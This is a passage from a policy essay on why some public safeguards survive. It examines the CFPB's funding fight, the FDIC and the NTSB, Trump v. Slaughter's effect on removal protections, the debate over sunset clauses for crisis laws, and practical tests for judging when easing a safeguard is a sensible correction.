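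The revised plan would keep 556 people, about a third of the original staff and less than half of those who remained. The agency said that number would be enough to carry out its legal duties. It also argued that the lower cap made it "mathematically impossible" to comply with the law without cutting staff.

The agency's own figures contradict that claim. In a letter to the agency, Alsobrooks, Warren and colleagues (2026) calculated that spending $108 million a quarter, with 1,234 employees, comes to $432 million a year, about $35 million below the cap. These senators oppose the cuts, but the agency's chief financial officer later supported their conclusion. According to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026), the officer told the court that the CFPB could keep its current staff and stay under the cap indefinitely, as long as its spending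 grew no faster than the index that adjusts the cap.

On June 19, 2026, the full appeals court in Washington refused to let the plan proceed immediately and sent it back to Jackson. On July 10, she paused that part of the case at both sides' request so that a new director could review the plan. Her ban on mass layoffs remains in force during the pause. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, the two sides must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue.

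Money and staff do not guarantee that an agency will use its powers. In the year to June 2026, the CFPB began one public enforcement action and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). It also ended 16 orders from earlier cases that still bound companies, most of which had already paid what they owed. The agency says it now focuses on cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Some of the closed investigations may have deserved to end, but one new case in a year is very little for an agency with over a thousand employees.

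The departures have also weakened the agency's internal work. Its inspector general rated its information security program at level 2 out of 5 and linked some of the weaknesses to the loss of staff, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. One person had become responsible for tracking all the agency's data. Its chief information officer replied that the rating left out significant improvements and that no major security incident had occurred that fiscal year.

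### The case for and against funding insulation

The main argument for funding a regulator outside annual appropriations is that regulators often have to impose costs on well-organized industries, and an annual spending bill gives those industries a regular chance to ask a few legislators to cut the regulator's budget or block a particular rule. Coffee described this kind of persistent lobbying. Steady funding also lets an agency hire people for work that takes years and avoids the budget delays that OPPR faced.

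Critics answer that elected officials use the same annual vote to correct an agency. Congress can use appropriations to move money between activities, require or forbid a specific project, and cut the budget of an agency that performs badly. Deciding how far to restrict a risky loan involves political choices as well as expertise, because a stricter rule protects some borrowers and leaves others unable to borrow. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, has accused the CFPB of "vague rules" and "limited accountability", according to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill* (2026).

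Congress has other ways to oversee the CFPB. The director testifies twice a year, GAO audits the agency's accounts, and the Senate confirms any permanent director. None of these changes the agency's budget, however. That requires a new law, which is difficult to pass except in years like 2025.

The accountability argument is stronger than the CFPB's defenders usually admit, and the past two years have strengthened it. Funding the agency outside annual appropriations left its budget political, because it gave most of the decision to one official whom the President can replace at any time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the director's nearly unilateral control may explain the large swings in the agency's budget. Requests reached $729.4 million under Chopra and fell to zero under Vought, both without a vote in Congress.

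Funding an agency outside annual appropriations therefore protects it from Congress's annual vote but not from its own head. Dodd-Frank capped how much the director could request but set no minimum, just as the law on OPPR capped staff without setting a minimum. Congress apparently expected that a later Congress might be hostile but assumed that the director would want the agency to function. Courts have since ruled that the director must request what the agency reasonably needs, which provides part of the missing minimum. But the director still decides how much that is, and a judge will find it much harder to overrule a low request than a request for nothing.

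An annual appropriation would have protected the CFPB differently. When Congress appropriates a definite sum, a 1974 law generally requires the executive branch to spend it or ask Congress to cancel it. An agency head could not have set the sum at zero by letter. This protection is also limited, because the second Trump administration has withheld appropriated money from other programs. A permanent source that automatically pays an agency a minimum amount would protect it best from both threats, but would also make it the hardest for voters to correct.

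### The nominee and the bill

Trump's nominee for permanent director is Brian Johnson, who was the CFPB's deputy director in Trump's first term and later a Capital One executive, according to Heltman's *CFPB director nomination hearing* (2026). At his hearing on July 23, Johnson said he had an "open mind" about how many employees the agency needs, Law360 reported in *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*. The Senate Banking Committee approved him on September 17 in a 13–11 party-line vote, according to Mondaq (2026). Vought was no longer acting director by then, and Mark Paoletta has run the agency since August 1.

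The full Senate did not appear to have voted on Johnson by early December. If the nomination is still pending when the new Congress meets in January, the Senate would generally have to return it, and the President would have to submit it again. The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump’s SEC nominees Johnson and Levine to full Senate* (2026) explains this procedure for nominees to another agency. If the new Democratic majority refuses to confirm Johnson, the CFPB could remain under acting directors, whom the Senate has had no chance to question or reject for the post.

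House Republicans want to make the CFPB depend on annual appropriations. The House Financial Services Committee approved Barr's bill to do so, H.R. 10184, on September 16 by 28 votes to 21, with every Democrat opposed. The bill would also stop the agency from carrying unspent money into the next year, give it its own inspector general, and raise the asset threshold at which it examines banks from $10 billion to $30 billion.

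National Law Review (2026) considered the bill very unlikely to pass this year. The bill still needed to clear three other House committees and the full House in September, and then win 60 votes in the Senate.

In June, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed their own bill to restore the agency's full funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Democrats' control of the Senate next year will help them block any new version of H.R. 10184, but Trump could veto their bill.

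## Why the FDIC and the NTSB lasted

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has lasted since 1933 on premiums from banks, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents since 1967 on money that Congress votes each year. The CFPB lost a third of its staff despite its independent funding. The source of an agency's money therefore can't fully explain whether the agency lasts. A better explanation for the FDIC and the NTSB is that people outside government depend on their routine work. Both have still had weak periods, and the Supreme Court has recently given presidents more control over the NTSB.

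### How the FDIC works

About 4,000 American banks closed in 1933, and many depositors lost part of their savings. Congress created the FDIC that June over the objections of the American Bankers Association, which thought careful banks would pay for reckless ones. President Roosevelt also had doubts. The insurance began on January 1, 1934, and at first covered $2,500 per depositor. Only nine insured banks failed that year, though many of the weakest had already closed.

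Banks pay the FDIC premiums based on their size and how risky it thinks they are. For example, a bank charged 5 cents per $100 on a base of $10 billion pays $5 million a year. The premiums go into a fund that held about $137 billion at the end of 2024, or 1.28 percent of the deposits it insured. Because the fund is so small relative to those deposits, depositors also have to believe that the government would cover a shortfall, and the FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury. The fund also covers the FDIC's running costs, which are more than $2 billion a year, and the FDIC's board sets that budget without a vote in Congress.

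When a bank fails, the regulator that licensed it usually closes it on a Friday and puts the FDIC in charge. By then the FDIC has often secretly invited other banks to bid for the deposits. The winner typically reopens the branches by Monday. The FDIC then sells whatever the buyer did not want and shares the proceeds among uninsured depositors and other creditors. No depositor has lost insured money since 1934.

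Olson's argument about concentrated costs and scattered benefits does not apply to the FDIC as it does to most bank regulation. Households know they benefit from deposit insurance because banks advertise it at every branch. The banks that pay for it benefit too, since a small bank could hardly compete with JPMorgan Chase for deposits if customers feared losing their money. Few legislators would gain by proposing to end it.

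The FDIC also gets regular practice with real failures. It closed 489 banks between 2008 and 2013, including 157 in 2010, and has closed a few in most years since. An office that waits for a pandemic can only run drills, which are a poor substitute.

People with insured deposits have little reason to avoid a reckless bank because they cannot lose their money, so the government has to supervise banks more closely. The FDIC's long survival is evidence that depositors and banks want the insurance, but not that Congress designed it well.

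### The FDIC's weak years

From 1996 to 2006, over 90 percent of banks paid the FDIC no premiums. A 1996 law prohibited the FDIC from charging sound, well-run banks while its reserves exceeded 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and the reserves stayed above that level because few banks failed. Brokerage firms such as Merrill Lynch moved billions of dollars of their customers' cash into insured banks they owned, and the FDIC could not charge those banks for the extra coverage.

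FDIC officials spent years asking Congress to let them collect premiums in good times. Congress agreed in 2006, but it also gave banks $4.7 billion in credits for what they had paid before 1997, so many still paid little in 2007. The deposit insurance fund then fell from $52 billion at the end of 2007 to a $21 billion deficit at the end of 2009. The FDIC had to make banks prepay three years of premiums during a recession, which raised about $46 billion.

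A small charge in the quiet years would have raised about as much as the 2009 shortfall. Americans held an average of roughly $4.5 trillion in insured banks over that decade, so five cents per $100 would have raised about $2.25 billion a year, or $22 billion in ten years.

The FDIC's staff also shrank, from well over 10,000 in the early 1990s, after the savings and loan crisis, to about 4,500 by 2007. Much of that cut was reasonable because the failed banks of the 1980s no longer needed attention. But the division that closes banks was down to a little over 200 people, and no bank failed between June 2004 and February 2007, so newer employees had never closed one. To handle the new failures, the FDIC opened temporary offices and rehired retirees who remembered the previous crisis. By 2010 it had more than 8,000 employees.

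The Dodd-Frank Act raised the fund's minimum to 1.35 percent of insured deposits and let it grow beyond that in good years. Staffing remained a problem. Signature Bank of New York failed in March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC later found in its own review that since 2020 about 40 percent of its posts for examining large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. In 2025, the FDIC planned to cut its workforce by about a fifth.

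### How the NTSB works

Federal officials have investigated aircraft accidents since 1926, first at the Commerce Department. In 1966, Congress combined this work with rail, highway, marine and pipeline investigations in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which opened in 1967 and was attached to the new Department of Transportation. A 1974 law separated the board from the department because it often had to criticize the department's agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB grew out of a reorganization more than out of one crisis, so it is a less direct model for a post-crisis safeguard than the FDIC.

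After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team to the site. It invites the companies, unions and agencies involved to join as "parties", which supply engineers who know the equipment. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The staff collect wreckage, recordings and records, usually for a year or more, and write a report. The board members then vote in public on the probable cause and on recommendations to whoever could prevent another accident.

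The NTSB cannot fine an airline, ground a plane or order anyone to adopt its recommendations. By law, people suing for damages may not use the board's report as evidence, so a company risks less by cooperating with the board than with a regulator. Airlines and manufacturers also need passengers to believe that somebody competent has found out why a plane crashed, and a company's own explanation would convince few people.

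RAND researchers who studied the NTSB in the late 1990s warned that the parties to an investigation often face large lawsuits over the same accident, which gives them a reason to steer the investigation. They also found that the board's staff were badly overworked. An industry may value an investigator partly because the industry can influence the investigation.

### Budgets, cases and recommendations

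The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026) asks for $145 million, a little over 40 cents per American, to employ the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, plus $42 million in one-time money. Congress gave the board $145 million for fiscal 2025, and the President requested the same amount for 2026, which the NTSB noted was $3 million below the level Congress had authorized. At 3 percent inflation, a budget that stays the same for two years loses about 6 percent of its value.

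The NTSB's budget has been steady over a longer period. OpenTheBooks' *National Transportation Safety Board* lists outlays of $65 million in 2002 and an estimated $131 million in 2024, an increase of roughly 16 percent after inflation. Cutting an agency this small rarely saves enough money to be worthwhile, and a legislator who tried would have to explain the attempt after the next crash.

*Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) reports that the NTSB had more than 1,000 open cases in March 2026. Most involve small private aircraft. These cases keep investigators in practice between airline disasters. No American airline had a crash that killed dozens of people between February 2009 and January 2025, so an agency that handled only airline disasters would have had almost nothing to do for 16 years. The NTSB still had an experienced team in January 2025, when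 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. It finished that investigation in about a year.

The cases also help with the prevention paradox, because voters and legislators can see each NTSB investigation. The agency's full effect is hard to quantify because, as its chair, Jennifer Homendy, writes in the *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, "we measure success in what does not occur".

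The usual measure of the NTSB's influence is the share of its recommendations that recipients accept. Published figures range from about 73 percent to a little over 80 percent. Some of the difference may come from whether the figures count recommendations that are still open. The board tracks each recommendation until it closes, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says this usually takes several years. For example, if recipients accept 73 of 100 recommendations, reject 16 and leave 11 open, the acceptance rate is 73 percent of all recommendations but 82 percent of closed ones.

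Either figure is high for a body that cannot compel anyone, but neither shows how slow and uneven the results have been. The NTSB began recommending automatic systems to stop trains from colliding around 1970, after a crash in Connecticut. Congress required such systems in 2008, and railroads finished installing them in 2020, so the recommendation counts as accepted even though it took half a century. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism center's analysis, which found that the rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, or 6 percent. The board made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. Six months later, in July 2026, the NTSB chair credited Congress with historic steps but said the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps.

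The board could raise the rate by recommending only what companies already planned to do, so a high rate alone is weak evidence that the NTSB makes transport safer.

### Similar bodies that fared worse

The NTSB is small, has almost no regulatory power and investigates things that frighten people. Three other federal bodies had some or all of these features and did much worse.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | Workload | What happened |
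|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Statute | Annual appropriations | Over 1,000 open cases | Still operating |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Homeland Security Department's budget | Three reports in three years | Administration dismissed all members in January 2025 |
| Chemical Safety Board | Statute | Annual appropriations | Usually a few new cases a year | White House proposed closing it |
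| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute | Annual appropriations | About 30 reports a year | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The board was modeled on the NTSB, but nearly all its members, who were government officials and corporate security experts, had other jobs, and it could not compel anyone to hand over documents. Its third report, in 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into senior officials' email. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, when the Homeland Security Department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees on the second Trump administration's first full day. The dismissals did not require a vote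 in Congress, and the board never finished the investigation.

The Chemical Safety Board is a closer match for the NTSB. Congress authorized it in 1990, and it opened in 1998 to investigate explosions and leaks at chemical plants. It costs about $14 million a year. Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed abolishing it, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the White House tried again, arguing that the board duplicated other agencies' work and recommended policies it had no power to create or enforce. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations either. This limit makes industries more willing to accept an investigator, but it also lets critics call it useless.

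The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on scientific questions from 1972. It published about 750 reports, so it had plenty of practice, and it cost around $22 million a year. The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 wanted to show they would cut Congress's own budget first. Some also thought the office was slow and had resented its doubts about missile defense in the 1980s. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed in September 1995 with its statute still in force, much like OPPR. GAO now does some of the same work.

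The clearest difference that could explain why the NTSB outlasted the other three bodies is who would notice if its work stopped. Airlines, pilots' unions, aircraft makers and victims' families all deal with the NTSB directly. The Office of Technology Assessment served mainly congressional committees, and a new majority decided it could do without the advice. Small size, weak powers and a modest budget cannot explain the NTSB's survival, because the other three bodies had them too. A statute helps, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked one, but having one did not save the Office of Technology Assessment.

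The same test gives a more awkward result for the FDIC, because a similar insurer failed. In 1934 Congress set up the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation for the institutions that made most home loans. Like the FDIC, it offered savers a visible benefit and charged premiums. In the 1980s it did not have enough money to close its failed institutions, so many stayed open and lost more. Congress abolished it in 1989 and moved its customers' insurance to the FDIC, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Public demand for deposit insurance preserved savers' coverage but not the agency that provided it. Eight states had also tried deposit insurance between 1908 and 1930, and all of their schemes collapsed.

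Studying only the agencies that survived would have hidden all this. Suppose a government creates 40 investigative boards, all of them small and without the power to regulate, and four last for 50 years. Someone who interviews only those four might recommend that every new board be small and unable to regulate, even though the 36 that closed had the same design.

A handful of bodies is too few to establish a cause, even with the failures included. The explanation that some lasted because outsiders depend on their work also came after the outcomes were known. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since airlines may trust the NTSB because it has had more than 50 years to earn their trust. The explanation can still be tested. If it is right, a new investigator with few cases and no regular users should be easy to close, even if Congress creates it by statute.

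### Dismissal protection from 1935 to 2020

Dismissal protection, a legal rule that lets the President remove an official only for stated causes, also seemed to protect members of the NTSB. The NTSB's statute allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a president who dislikes a member's views would have to wait until the member's five-year term ends.

The Supreme Court approved this kind of rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because they disagreed on policy. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had ruled that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In Humphrey's case, it held that the FTC was different because the commission's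 work was more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the executive branch. Congress then gave similar protection to the members of dozens of boards.

The distinction became hard to defend as the Court's view of executive power widened. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces the Court's doubts to 1988, when the Court said the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) ended the CFPB director's removal protection, largely because the director ran a powerful agency alone. The ruling left an exception for expert boards with several members that did not "wield substantial executive power". The NTSB seemed to fit that description better than almost any other agency.

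### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who needs subordinates to use it and must therefore be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, and the Court considered all three powers executive.

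The majority's practical argument was that voters don't know whom to hold accountable when officials whom nobody can remove make a bad decision. Roberts added that shielding an agency from the President tends to make it more dependent on Congress, so politics still affects its work. The CFPB's recent history somewhat supports this argument, but it also shows what an official who answers only to the President can do to an agency.

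Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. The Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment, and she found early opinion on the question much more divided than Roberts did. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but accepted the dissenters' worry that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known the President would control them, and that a president could now veto any attempt to take the power back.

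The Court left several questions open:

- It treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception because of its resemblance to the early national banks. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. A district court had kept Lisa Cook in office while that case went on, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* recounts.
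- It did not decide whether Congress can protect judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court.
- It noted that some offices have no executive power at all, and cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

The last point might have covered an accident investigator.

### What the ruling changed for the two bodies

The White House fired Alvin Brown, a Democrat whom Biden had appointed to the NTSB, in a brief email on May 5, 2025. The email gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown sued a month later. Democracy Forward (2025), the legal group representing him, argued that the NTSB was the kind of expert board without substantial executive power whose members the Supreme Court had left protected from removal at will. Brown also claimed that race had played a part in his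 removal.

Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on October 31, 2026, ruling that after *Slaughter* the NTSB's members exercise executive power too. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (Moore, 2026) reports that she counted issuing binding regulations among their executive functions. The NTSB's regulations are minor, covering things such as how soon an operator has to report an accident. But the board can also issue subpoenas, and it hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended. A board that only investigated and published its findings might still have a case for protection from removal, though one trial judge's ruling on the NTSB does not settle that.

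The protection had done little for Brown even while it was formally in force. The lawsuit took almost 17 months, and his term was due to end two months later. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reports that, while it was pending, the Senate confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, to his seat by 50 votes to 45. Funk notes that dismissals from independent boards were extremely rare before 2025. Presidents' restraint probably protected NTSB members at least as much as the statute did.

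In March 2026, the White House fired a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican. It accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings, all of which he denied. If true, these would be good reasons to remove anyone, and the old rule would have allowed it, but Inman could have made the government prove the accusations in court.

Neither dismissal is known to have resulted from a finding the President disliked. Trump kept Homendy, a Democrat, as chair, and the board completed its report on the Washington collision, which involved both the Army and the FAA. But members who investigate a federal agency now know that the President can fire them before they vote. That could soften future reports, and outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

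The ruling changed little for the FDIC. The statute gives its appointed directors six-year terms but has never listed the causes for which a president may remove them. Two of the five seats on its board belong to the Comptroller of the Currency and the CFPB's director, whom the President could already replace. Custom protected the FDIC's chairs too. Biden left Jelena McWilliams, a Trump appointee, in charge for a year, until she resigned in February 2022 after a dispute with the board's Democrats. Depositors might not notice a change in leadership, because the FDIC insures their deposits whoever runs it, but banks would notice if it examined them more or less strictly.

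Congress still has ways to limit a president's control over a board. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, rules that require votes from both parties, and quorum rules, which stop a board from acting without enough members present. A president who fires enough members to break the quorum has to get replacements through the Senate or accept that the board cannot act. That would deter a president who wants to use the board but help one who wants it to stop working.

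The NTSB needs three members for a quorum. Vice Chairman Michael Graham announced that he would retire on October 2, 2026 (NTSB, 2026). Ryan (2026) pointed out in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that this would leave three members unless the Senate seated another first. With only three, one more resignation or dismissal would prevent the board from adopting reports, even if all its investigators stayed.

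## How to tell a sensible correction from a dangerous loss of protection

An agency can last for decades without being worth its cost. A safeguard is worth keeping if it prevents more loss than it costs, but hardly anyone knows how much loss a particular safeguard prevents. More practical tests give mixed results for the 2018 banking law and the CFPB cuts. They count against merging the pandemic directorate and, much more strongly, against leaving OPPR empty.

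### The case for easing crisis laws

Congress often writes crisis laws before anyone has established what caused the crisis. It created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the 2008 crash, but the Dodd-Frank Act became law six months before the commission reported, as the Mercatus Center (2015), a free-market research group, pointed out.

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that legislators in a crisis feel they must act, so they adopt proposals already drafted for another problem. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, required auditors to check a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. Congress took that requirement from a 1991 banking law and applied it to public companies of every size.

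Small companies found the audits very expensive, a common problem because many regulatory costs are fixed. If a reporting system costs every bank $50 million a year, and every bank earns 1 percent on its assets, the system takes a tenth of the profit of a bank with $50 billion in assets but only a four-hundredth of the profit of a bank with $2 trillion. The law firm Davis Polk argues that strict rules for every bank above $100 billion would push regional banks to grow until they could afford the cost, leaving the country with fewer, larger banks.

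Evidence that Dodd-Frank did this to small banks is weaker. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* notes that many banks in North Carolina closed during the crisis and after the law passed. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the closures alone don't show that the law caused them.

Governments also tend to add offices after a crisis without closing the ones that already do part of the work. Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes a ratchet in which Congress keeps adding new financial laws to the old ones until the system is hard to understand. McKinley argues in *Sunrises without Sunsets* that once an agency exists, the few people who benefit from it will defend it, while most citizens have no time to ask whether they still need it. If so, regular users like those who helped keep the NTSB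 alive could also keep a useless agency alive.

Haste doesn't explain every flaw in these laws. Romano counts Dodd-Frank's failure to do much about the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among its flaws. But *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) attributes this to a large majority in Congress that wanted mortgages to stay easy to get, and more time would not have changed their minds. Romano also points out that central bankers spent years negotiating the Basel agreements, with little pressure from the press, and still encouraged banks to take on large amounts of mortgages before 2008. Her evidence therefore supports reviewing rules after they are adopted more strongly than it supports delaying them.

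### Romano's expiry dates and Coffee's reply

Romano wants crisis laws on finance to expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. Each law would include criteria for judging it, such as whether banks had become sounder and whether small businesses were paying more for loans. Congress and the President would appoint a panel of outside experts, with its own budget, to recommend renewing, revising or repealing the law. Congressional committees would have a fixed time to consider the recommendation, after which it would go to a vote of the full chamber even if they had done nothing.

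She prefers expiry to an ordinary review because Congress is slow to fix its mistakes. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audits, and did so in Dodd-Frank, another crisis law. Expiry dates also have a fairly reassuring record. In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures adopted them for their agencies. The resulting reviews led states to close some minor agencies and improve others, although several states gave up the practice because legislators lacked the time.

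Congress rarely puts an expiry date on a financial law. Romano thinks this is mainly because legislators don't want to give a later Congress control over the laws they pass. But the USA PATRIOT Act, passed soon after the September 11 attacks, included expiry dates because members of both parties were uneasy about the new powers it gave the police.

Coffee thinks the industry would win the fight over renewal. In a statement published in Leiter Reports' *Coffee v. Bainbridge, Ribstein, & Romano* (2011), he wrote that Congress doesn't need a sunset rule because special interests regain control of the process anyway. He accepts that crisis laws contain flaws but says these usually disappear quickly. He worries more about whether any limit on risks to the whole financial system can last.

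Coffee's best example is bankers' pay. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage dangerous risks. Coffee reports that regulators drafted rules in 2011 and again in 2016, but the industry resisted. By 2018 regulators had adopted neither version, so the industry had avoided the restrictions without Congress having to repeal anything.

Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers also lobby in quiet years, and that large and small companies often want different rules. She argues that if the industry dominates the agencies, Coffee should welcome a review in Congress, where hearings would attract reporters. The easing of the bank rules partly supports both Coffee and Romano. Regulators made many of the changes in a technical process, but Congress, voting in public, also gave large regional banks more relief than Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor,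 had suggested.

The bigger problem with expiry is that a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, must win the votes. Supporters normally need only one chamber or the President to save a law from repeal. To keep a law past its expiry date, they need both chambers and the President, or enough votes to override a veto. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected expiry because a minority in Congress could destroy a program that most members wanted. Romano would limit debate so that a minority of senators could not block renewal, but a president could still veto it. A law can also lapse without serious opposition, as the core of the pandemic preparedness law did in 2023.

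Congress would then have trouble passing the safeguard again. Gould and Van Loo (2025) explain that rules against future harm impose costs now on firms that will fight them, while members of Congress think about the next election. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes Romano's emphasis on panic and attributes major financial laws to fragile coalitions and chance. If that is right, the coalition behind a law may no longer exist when the law comes up for renewal.

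Breyer proposed a similar review that keeps the compulsory vote, but a program would continue unless Congress voted to change it. Congress could add Romano's outside panel to this review. For protection against rare disasters, this seems better than expiry, because Congress would still have to look at the evidence but could not end the protection by neglect.

### Comparing cost with protection

In principle, a government should keep a safeguard if:

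annual risk × share of the loss averted × loss > annual cost

The left side is the loss the safeguard prevents in an average year. Suppose a financial crisis has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion, and a safeguard would avert 0.1 percent of that loss, or $10 billion. The safeguard then prevents an average of $200 million in losses a year (2 percent of $10 billion), so it is worth keeping if it costs less than that.

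The answer depends heavily on the share averted. With the same illustrative risk and loss:

| Share of the loss averted | Loss prevented in an average year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $200 million |
| 1% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |

A safeguard that costs $500 million a year breaks even if it averts 0.25 percent of the loss. It is poor value at 0.1 percent and very good value at 1 percent.

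Nobody can measure such small shares of the expected loss. One way to avert 0.1 percent of it is to lower the yearly chance of a crisis from 2 percent to 1.998 percent, and there have been far too few crises to detect that change. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the 2018 banking bill gave no percentage. Supporters of a rule can assume it averts 1 percent of the expected loss and opponents can assume 0.01 percent, and there isn't enough data to settle the disagreement.

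The share should include only losses that no other safeguard would prevent. An office that only repeats another's work therefore prevents almost no losses, however important the work is. The cost should include loans that banks no longer make as well as money spent on staff and reports.

### What quiet years can show

The annual risk of disaster is also uncertain, and a decade without one does little to narrow the estimate. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82 percent if the annual risk is 2 percent, and about 95 percent if it is 0.5 percent.

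Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be only about 54 percent sure of the lower one after ten quiet years, and would need about 145 quiet years to become 90 percent sure. Yet whether a safeguard is worth keeping can depend on which rate is right. In the first example, the safeguard prevents $200 million of losses a year if the risk is 2 percent, but only $50 million if it is 0.5 percent. If it costs $100 million, it is worth keeping only at the higher rate.

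A disaster is much stronger evidence about the annual risk of disaster than a quiet decade is. Someone who thinks that risk is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 2 percent should be 80 percent sure of the higher figure after a year with a disaster, because a disaster is four times as likely at that rate. People who worry more after a crisis may therefore be reasoning well, even if Congress responds with a badly drafted law.

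### Five practical tests

When nobody can fill in the numbers, it is still possible to check how carefully a government is making a change:

- **Evidence before the change:** Someone has shown that the safeguard costs too much or that the risk has fallen, and has more to go on than a few quiet years.
- **A substitute in place:** Another rule or office already does the work, so removing the safeguard adds little to the expected loss.
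- **Monitoring of the released risk:** Someone has the job of noticing if the danger grows after the change.
- **A way back:** Officials can restore the safeguard quickly, so a mistake costs a year or two of protection instead of a decade.
- **Timing:** The change doesn't come during an emergency or while the risk is building up.

Removing a very expensive safeguard might be justified even if the change fails some of these tests, but a change that fails most of them and saves very little is much harder to justify.

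| Test | 2018 banking law | Directorate merger | OPPR vacancy | CFPB cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Good for a $100 billion threshold, thin for $250 billion | About the size of the council's staff, not about pandemics | A complaint about cost | Acting director estimated the agency's needs after he had stopped requesting money |
| Substitute | Partial: lighter stress tests and liquidity rules | Partial: specialists stayed, senior post went | Weak: other White House staff, who also left | Partial: state attorneys general |
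| Monitoring | Federal Reserve stress test, later every two years | No known White House review | Lost along with the staff | Continues with fewer people |
| Way back | Federal Reserve can reapply standards, but slowly | President can restore the unit at once | President can appoint a director at once, but staff take longer | Director can request more money by letter, but only Congress can raise the cap |
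| Timing | Banks were paying shareholders more than they earned | A new Ebola outbreak began | Bird flu was spreading | No emergency |

### The 2018 banking law

Raising the threshold from $50 billion to about $100 billion was a recalibration. Tarullo had suggested that figure while he was a regulator. Coffee, who criticizes much of the easing, agreed that $50 billion was probably too low, though he thought $250 billion might be too high. Much less evidence supported exempting a bank with $200 billion in assets, and the regulators' later decision to drop the liquidity coverage ratio requirement for a bank that size was closer to erosion.

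Raising the threshold to $100 billion also caused trouble in practice. Davis Polk reads the Federal Reserve inspector general's report as linking the 2018 law to weaker supervision of Silicon Valley Bank only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Supervisors believed they should treat it like a much smaller bank, even though it was growing fast. The higher threshold was defensible, but the Federal Reserve should have made sure examiners kept watching the newly exempted banks.

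Restoring protections took too long to help Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve never used its power to reapply stricter standards to the bank, and regulators proposed to undo much of the easing of the rules only after it had failed.

Supporters of the easing would dispute the conclusion about banks above $100 billion. The American Action Forum argues that no capital requirement could have saved a bank from such large withdrawals in about ten hours. That is probably true of the run itself, but a liquidity rule could have forced the bank to change a year earlier.

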